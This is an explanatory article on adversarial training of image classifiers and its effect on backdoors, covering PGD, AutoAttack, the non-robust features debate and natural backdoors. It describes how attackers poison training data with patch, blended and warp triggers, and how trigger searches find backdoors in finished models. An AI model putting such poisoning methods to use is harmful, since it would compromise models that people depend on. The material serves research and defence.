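# Adversarial Training with L^p-Bounded Perturbations: Its Effect on Backdoors and Its Cost in Accuracy

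## Adversarial training, norm-bounded perturbations and backdoors

Adversarial training trains a machine learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small malicious changes in its inputs. An attacker can create an input called an adversarial example by altering a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but an ordinary neural network misclassifies it. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, and the model trains on the changed image with its original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method fast enough to be practical, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work follows.

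A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an output an attacker chose whenever a particular mark, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. The attack on neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Adversarial training grew out of work on adversarial examples, but between about 2020 and 2024 several groups tested how it affects backdoors.

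Adversarial training is still the standard defence against adversarial examples. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists it as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes it as the most widely studied and benchmarked family. However, NIST notes that generating the altered images takes a lot of computation and that training on them usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make, so a model trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another.

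### Measuring a change to an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its images have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest difference it can record is 1/255 on this scale.

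A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 changes, one for each value, and a norm condenses that list into a single size. The general formula for the L^p norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is the size of that change. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that change, no matter by how much.

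These norms can give very different sizes for changes to the same image. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the L0 norm is 3, the L2 norm is about 1.73 and the L∞ norm is 1. Brightening every value by 8/255, which is hard to see, gives an L0 norm of 3,072, an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L∞ norm of 0.031. The two changes are almost the same size by the L2 norm, but the first is about 32 times larger by the L∞ norm.

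The perturbation bound ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines a threat model as the set of valid images whose distance from the original is at most ε. This set is a ball around the original image, although for the L∞ norm the ball is a box, since each value may move up or down by ε independently of the others. The usual bounds for the L∞ norm are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, a common bound is 0.5. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, this allows a change of only about 2.3/255 in each, but an attacker may instead change a single value by half its range.

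### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put a worst case inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training examples (x, y). The inner maximisation simulates an attacker by finding the allowed perturbation that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that perturbation. If the loss were small at the worst point of every ball, no perturbation within the bound could fool the model on those examples. The objective guarantees nothing about changes outside the bound, and it treats the label y as correct.

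Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Goodfellow and colleagues started from linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total grows by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With thousands of inputs, many invisible changes add up to a large one. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and so proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input value.

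On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way with ε = 0.25. Adversarial training reduced this error to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the training has to search for harmful ones.

A single step turned out to be too weak for larger bounds. Mądry and colleagues found that a network could overfit to the one-step attack and show no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps. They trained instead against projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the bound and repeats this update:

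x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each input value to raise the loss. PGD uses only its sign, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the allowed range to it. For the L∞ norm, this means limiting each value's total change to ε and keeping the value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights 2, −3 and 1. It answers "class A" when the weighted sum of the inputs (the score) is positive, and class A is the correct answer. The original input is (0.60, 0.40, 0.50), which has a score of 0.50. This example uses ε = 0.10, α = 0.06 and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)). At the random start below, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.82, 1.23, −0.41). Its sign is (−1, +1, −1), so a step lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second.

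| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random start | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| After the step of 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| After projection | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The first input has moved 0.12 from its original value, so the projection returns it to 0.50. The other two are still within the bound and do not change. A second update brings the score to −0.07, and the classifier now gives the wrong answer. A third reaches (0.50, 0.50, 0.40), with score −0.10, and the attack stops because every input has moved by the full 0.10 allowed. No permitted change could lower the score further, since the largest possible fall is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.10 × 6 = 0.60.

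Adversarial training now updates the weights on this altered input, still with the label "class A". One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives weights of about 2.26, −2.74 and 1.21. The worst-case score rises from −0.10 to about 0.25, so no perturbation within the bound can flip the answer for this example any longer. Each unit of weight lowers the worst-case score by ε, so using an input that separates the classes only weakly can lower that score more than it raises it, even if the input helps on unaltered data. Such an input is the simplest case of a non-robust feature, a pattern that helps predict the label but that a perturbation within the bound can reverse.

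For a linear classifier, a single sign step of size ε finds the worst point. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so PGD takes several steps and recomputes the direction at each. Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. From these experiments they conjectured, but did not prove, that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better.

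They trained their CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255, using seven steps of 2/255 each. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reaches 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. Seven steps also require seven extra gradient computations for every parameter update, which keeps single-step training attractive. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA* how single-step training tends to fail. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy against PGD can collapse to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises.

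### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

PGD can be too weak. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to its fixed step size and part to the standard cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the model seems robust only because the search failed. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer,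 and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it has since become the standard. RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models from which Bunzel took his data, uses it throughout. But AutoAttack only tries changes within the bound and does not test for triggers, so research on backdoors needs a separate measure.

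### Backdoors and their triggers

An injected backdoor is planted by an attacker who tampers with the training data or the training process. Gu and colleagues considered customers who pay someone else to train a model or who download a trained one. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to the one the trigger should produce, and trains the model as usual. Tampering with the training data in this way is called poisoning.

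In their MNIST experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner of the image. When the attack aimed at a single target digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave almost every image with the trigger the attacker's label. For a road-sign detector, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

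Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the BadNets trigger as

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication value by value. The patch therefore completely replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In their experiments, t is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels or smaller. This is a patch trigger, meaning that it changes a few pixels by a large amount.

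A whole-image trigger changes most pixels, usually slightly. The first widely used example comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who mixed a second picture, such as a drawing of Hello Kitty, faintly into the whole photograph:

x̃ = (1 − α) · x + α · t

Here α is the blend ratio, not the PGD step size. Each value changes by α times the difference between the trigger and the original, so a small α makes the trigger hard to see. The attacker can use a small α in the training data to attract less notice and a larger one during the attack to succeed more often. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time.

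Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a distortion of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. They place a coarse grid of points over the image (4 by 4 in their experiments), give each point a small random displacement, and enlarge the grid into a smooth field M that specifies where each pixel of the new image takes its colour from. The triggered image is x̃ = W(x, M), where W is the warping operation and M is the same for every image. At first their networks learned tiny pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added training images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 the resulting model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and gave the target label to 99.55% of warped ones.

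Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of any class and relabels them as the target class, so a person checking the data might notice a dog labelled as a bird. Clean-label poisoning avoids such mismatches by adding the trigger only to images already in the target class.

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label. A successful attack has a high rate and also keeps clean accuracy close to that of an ordinary model, because a visible drop might lead the user to reject the model.

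A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a model trained normally on clean data, so it requires no attacker during training. The most similar concept in the literature on adversarial examples is the universal perturbation, a single small change that causes a model to misclassify most images it is added to.

### Why researchers expected adversarial training to help

Model hardening is additional or modified training meant to make a model harder to attack. Adversarial training is its best-known form. A developer can use it from the start, on data that may contain poisoned images, or later, on a finished model that may already have a backdoor.

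Gao and colleagues explain in their introduction why adversarial training might work against backdoors. An adversarially trained model keeps its prediction when someone makes small perturbations to an image. Adding a trigger also perturbs the image, so the prediction might not change then either. The expectation persists in a more general form in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), which describes adversarial training as a defence against data poisoning as well as adversarial examples.

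In 2017, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognize particular properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. Unlike the mistakes that adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is a rule that the model has correctly learned from bad data.

The optimistic argument also makes two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the trigger is a small change under the norm used in training, but a patch that replaces pixels can lie far outside an L∞ bound of 8/255. The second is that the labels are correct. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered images carry the attacker's label, and the min-max objective trains the model to keep predicting that label under perturbation.

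The experiments test whether a model that is robust to small changes is also robust to triggers. Researchers train a model adversarially, with a backdoor in the data, in the model or in neither, and then measure the attack success rate and the remaining clean accuracy.

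## Why adversarial training discards low-level features that predict the label

Ordinary training favours any pattern that helps a classifier predict the label, including ones too faint for a person to see. The three-input example above showed how adversarial training can penalize weight on such a pattern. A group at MIT studied the case of thousands of such inputs, first in a mathematical model and then in experiments on CIFAR-10.

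### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, considered a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, x₃, … ~ N(ηy, 1), independently, for the d weak features

The strong feature is always +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted from zero by a small amount η toward the correct label.

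With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the strong feature alone predicts the label correctly for 95% of inputs, while the sign of a single weak feature is right for only 51.2%. But the noise in 10,000 independent weak features mostly cancels when a classifier averages them. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is right for 99.87% of inputs.

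An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η, subtracts 0.06y from each weak feature. This change is small compared with the feature's spread of 1, but it moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the averaging classifier is right for only 0.13% of inputs. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.94 in size but keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature still scores 95%.

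| Largest change per feature | Accuracy of the average of the weak features | Accuracy of the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

The weak features are therefore worth using only if the bound is below about 0.0135, where their average predicts the label better than the strong feature does, even under attack. Above that, the strong feature is the better predictor.

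### Why no classifier can have both

A cleverer classifier might combine the two sources of information and keep most of both accuracies. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it cannot. Write e for the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Then against an L∞ attacker with ε of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and a model with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

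The proof works because this attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. In unaltered data, the strong and weak features point to different classes for 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they conflict for 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. A classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, so it must treat them alike. If its clean accuracy is 99%, it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the conflicts in unaltered data, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. For the other 5% of attacked inputs, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class. A classifier could be right there only by making mistakes on the unaltered inputs where both agree, and those are so common that using its 1% of allowed errors on them would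 add much less accuracy under attack.

The limit comes from the data distribution, so a larger training set would not remove it. Even the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy on this task has almost no robustness.

A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues describes the classifiers that training produces. It covers linear classifiers trained with a support vector machine's loss, and it requires slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 for d = 10,000). Ordinary training produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of exactly zero, and the resulting classifier's clean and robust accuracy both equal p. As in the three-input example, when ε is at least 2η, the attacker can take away more than a weak feature adds on average, so setting the feature's weight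 to zero lowers the loss.

They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels with almost no correlation with the label. The adversarially trained one put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. At least for linear models, then, much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from leaving out weakly correlated features.

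Because a deep network has no single weight for each pixel, Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and outlines in the image for adversarially trained ones. Attacking the adversarially trained networks with perturbations much larger than those used in training often produced images that looked like another class, while the same attack on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original. They described this work as exploratory, and it is only indirect evidence that deep networks also drop weak features.

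### Separating the features of CIFAR-10

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the idea on deep networks by editing the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, they measure a feature by two averages:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

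robust usefulness = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero, but an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero. In the example above, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, and a change of 0.06 turns this into −0.95. The attacker can reduce the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.84. Ordinary training depends on usefulness alone, so it favours the average of the weak features.

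Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter. They first trained a ResNet-50 (a common type of image network) adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an L2 bound of 0.5. Then they made a new version of each training image in four steps:

1. Record the activations in the network's last layer before the output when it processes the original image.
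2. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its class.
3. Adjust the pixels of that second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its activations come close to the recorded ones.
4. Give the result the label of the original image.

The new image has roughly the same values as the original for every feature the robust network uses. Everything else about it comes from the random starting image, so it has no connection with the label. These new images make up the robust set. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

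| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 bound 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set gave a network that resisted many attacks, though far fewer than the adversarially trained network did. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so a weak attack does not explain the result. Networks of other types behaved similarly, which makes it unlikely that the images had just stored the first network's weights. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the non-robust features in the data, since ordinary training without them produces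 a much less vulnerable model. Images in the control set look mostly like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person, but a network trained on them classified 87.68% of real test images correctly.

A second experiment isolated the non-robust features more sharply. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to perturb each training image, within an L2 bound of 0.5, so that an ordinary network predicted a chosen wrong class. They then labeled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog with invisible changes might be labeled "cat". In one version, the random-label set, they picked the wrong class at random. In the other, the shifted-label set, they used the next class in the list, so all images of one class received the same wrong label.

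Every label in the shifted-label set disagrees with what a person sees, but networks trained on it gave the correct label to 43.7% of the original, unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%. Networks trained on the random-label set reached 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% after training on the shifted-label set and 87.9% after training on the random-label set. The networks could only have learned this from the perturbations, and what they learned generalized to new images.

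The shifted-label set also tests whether a network relies more on visible or invisible patterns. A network that learned from the visible content would label a dog as the next class. The trained network scored 16.2% on these shifted labels and 43.7% on the correct ones, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, a new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which shows that these perturbations contained little that a new network could use.

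*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl et al., 2021) perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within an L∞ bound of 8/255 and kept the correct labels. Training on these images instead of clean ones reduced clean accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size only reduced it to 90.52%. Relabelling the perturbed images with the wrong class predicted by the network used to compute the perturbations made training work almost as well as on clean images. This strongly supports the view that adversarial perturbations carry information about a class. These perturbations stayed fixed throughout training, whereas adversarial training computes new ones at every step, so a network cannot come to depend on any one of them.

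### What follows for triggers and for clean accuracy

These results matter for backdoors because a trigger can exploit the same weak patterns as an adversarial example. In the Gaussian model, suppose an attacker adds the same pattern to every input of class +1, lowering each weak feature by 0.06. The averaging classifier assigns 99.87% of these inputs to class −1. The pattern is a natural backdoor, and it resembles a whole-image trigger because it changes every weak feature slightly. It has no effect on the classifier that adversarial training produces, because that classifier gives the weak features no weight.

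The protection does not extend to the strong feature, x₁. An attacker who sets x₁ to −1 changes one of the 10,001 values by at most 2, and the adversarially trained classifier then assigns every input to class −1. The change does not affect the averaging classifier. Adversarial training makes the model rely on the one feature that a large, local change can control, and a patch in poisoned training data can itself become a strong feature.

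The features that adversarial training discards also depend on the norm, because the norm limits which changes the attacker in the inner loop can make. The patterns that an L∞-bounded perturbation can reverse are mostly spread over many values, whereas an L2 bound also allows a larger change to a few values.

Discarding these patterns also lowers clean accuracy, because they carried real information about the label. In the Gaussian model, accuracy falls from 99.87% to 95%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it fell from 95.25% to 90.83% with an L2 bound of 0.5, and the loss can be larger with other bounds.

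A model does not have to discard a pattern entirely. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes whose inputs form clouds with normal distributions, one around μ and the other around −μ, with the same spread. The best ordinary classifier gives each direction a weight equal to the mean in that direction divided by the variance. A direction with little variance gets a large weight, which is also what makes it easy to attack. For small bounds, and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces the true variance s in each direction by

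s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as ε grows. With λ = 10, for illustration, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, so the weight on that direction falls to about 7% of its former value. A variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the weight keeps 84%. The model grows less sensitive in precisely the directions where a small change matters most, and the larger the bound, the stronger the effect.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training misses this classifier because it also puts weight on an unneeded brittle feature, but adversarial training finds it with no loss of accuracy. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For real photographs, the size of the conflict depends on how much of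 the information about the label is found only in non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for some benchmarks, and they found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) still describes the trade-off as a longstanding problem and cites both earlier papers for explanations.

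### Objections to the feature account

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, along with the group's replies. Several commenters had run their own experiments.

One concern was that visible features might have leaked into the perturbations. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts with no correlation with them. But each perturbation pushes it 0.1 towards the assigned label, and a network might learn to use this slight correlation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear model that could use only provably robust features. Trained on the random-label set, the model reached 23.5% on the real test images, so leakage explains at least part of the 63.3%. Trained on the shifted-label set, it reached 6.81%, which is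 worse than guessing, because each image there still has the strong visible features of its original class, and a push of 0.1 cannot overcome them. Leakage therefore does not explain the 43.7% result, so that result is the better evidence.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, questioned the definition of useful, non-robust features because the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one could meet it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the definition permits this. They pointed out that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted-label set would have learned the visible features with the wrong labels and failed on the test images.

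Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that a network can learn from mislabelled images without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 images that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained to read digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own claim, since the new network can learn to classify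 real images only if the first network's errors reflect features that are useful for classifying them. Wallace's experiments weaken the idea that learning from mislabelled data requires adversarial perturbations, but they do not explain why those perturbations contain anything learnable.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fool one network without fooling ten others trained on the same task. To do so he added a second term to the PGD step, which keeps the other ten networks' answers correct. Both ordinary PGD and the new attack, with an L∞ bound of 8/255, fooled the original network almost every time. When he passed the altered images to a freshly trained network, the PGD perturbations still produced the target class 52.1% of the time, and the new ones 0.8%. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment:

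| Perturbations in the training set | Accuracy on the proper labels | Accuracy on the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks learned nothing useful about the real classes from his perturbations, so some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than features of the data. Even with ordinary PGD, his networks relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with a different network and an L2 bound, so networks do not always prefer invisible patterns.

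Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise with no non-robust features in the data. He generated images that were entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even when every pixel value changes by 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained to fit almost all 10,000 images, including the mislabeled ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one epoch gave a robust network, so the cause was overfitting to the wrong labels. He added that every distribution has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which would make the term meaningless.

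Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claimed only that as long as some useful features are fragile, repairing flaws in the models will not remove adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's result fits their explanation of why adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. In their experiments, the network types that learned most from the shifted-label set were also fooled most often by perturbations made for another network. Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer, and new networks learned nothing from them. The narrower claim is enough for the argument about adversarial training, which usually relies on PGD, because PGD perturbations did carry usable information in both sets of experiments. Engstrom and colleagues also agreed with another comment that L^p-bounded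 perturbations are a very small part of what a model ought to withstand.

Later work has mostly refined the account. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that these features are more than overfitting to noise in one training set. It suggests that people may miss them because human vision is less acute or cannot perceive fine patterns spread across an image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding beyond everyday photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows Nakkiran in distinguishing perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

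*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested how useful robust and non-robust features are in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Robust features worked nearly as well as the full images, while non-robust features were hardly usable. The paper calls the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training. This casts doubt on whether they describe anything important about the objects in the pictures. A classifier trained with labels still loses accuracy when it stops using them, however, because they do predict the label on that task.

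*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the feature account and proposes two reasons why adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features. The loss rises with each feature in the input that the attack reverses, and the dropped features interfered more harmfully with the others than the retained ones did. This explanation is a hypothesis from a simplified task in which the network must reproduce its input, but like the Gaussian model, it predicts that adversarial training leaves fewer, more robust features.

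*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary, unperturbed test images on which non-robust features mislead standard models and robust models do better. A feature that agrees with the label on average can still indicate the wrong label for a particular image, just as the strong feature in the Gaussian model is wrong for one input in twenty. The change in clean accuracy from adversarial training therefore reflects both the images the model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right.

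## Natural backdoors in models trained on clean data

In the Gaussian model, one fixed pattern moved almost every input of one class into the other, although nobody had tampered with the training data. In 2022 Guanhong Tao, Xiangyu Zhang and others, mostly at Purdue University, published three studies of such natural backdoors in real networks. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 models that other people had trained on clean data and posted online, and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. The other two studies proposed the model-hardening methods MOTH and DECK and compared them with adversarial training.

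An attacker needs only a copy of the model and a few sample images to use a natural backdoor. Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor, natural or injected. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the target label, the same trigger must work on most inputs, and a person must still recognise the original class. The last condition allows a visible trigger, such as a sticker on a photograph of a dog. Universal perturbations are narrower in that they must stay within an L∞ bound, but they need not lead to any particular label.

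### How to search for a trigger

No one can compute what a person would recognise, so the search replaces the fourth condition with a limit on the trigger's size. For a patch, the altered image x′ has the BadNets form, with a mask m that marks where a pattern t replaces the original pixels. An attacker who injects a backdoor chooses m and t before training. Here the model is already finished, and m and t are the unknowns. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

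E[ L(f(x′), target label) ] + λ · k · (size / β)ᵇ

The first term falls as the model f gives the target label to more of the patched images. The second keeps the trigger small. For a patch, the size is the number of changed pixels, and β is the largest number allowed. The exponent b is greater than 1, so the penalty is small well below the limit and very steep above it. If b = 10, for example, a trigger half the allowed size multiplies k by 0.001, and one 1.5 times the allowed size multiplies it by 58.

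The trigger search looks for a single m and t that work on all the sample images and lets pixels inside the mask take any colour, whereas PGD computes a separate bounded perturbation for each image.

The three-input classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1 has a natural backdoor of this kind. It outputs "class A" when the weighted sum is positive, and each input lies between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes only the second input, setting it to 1, the sum is at most 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so the classifier never outputs "class A", whatever the other two inputs are.

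A single mask and pattern poorly describe a whole-image trigger such as a colour filter. For these triggers, the search passes the image through an encoder, a network that converts it into a set of feature maps. A small layer, the only part the search adjusts, alters the feature maps, and a decoder turns them back into an image.

Tao and colleagues used 100 images for most searches on CIFAR-10 models and 300 on ImageNet models. They counted a trigger as a natural backdoor only if it was no larger than the trigger in the corresponding injected attack, and they measured its success on the full test set. The total of 315 therefore depends partly on the trigger sizes used in earlier attacks. As a check, they ran the search on models with injected backdoors, and it recovered working triggers, most of which looked like the injected ones.

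### How common natural backdoors are

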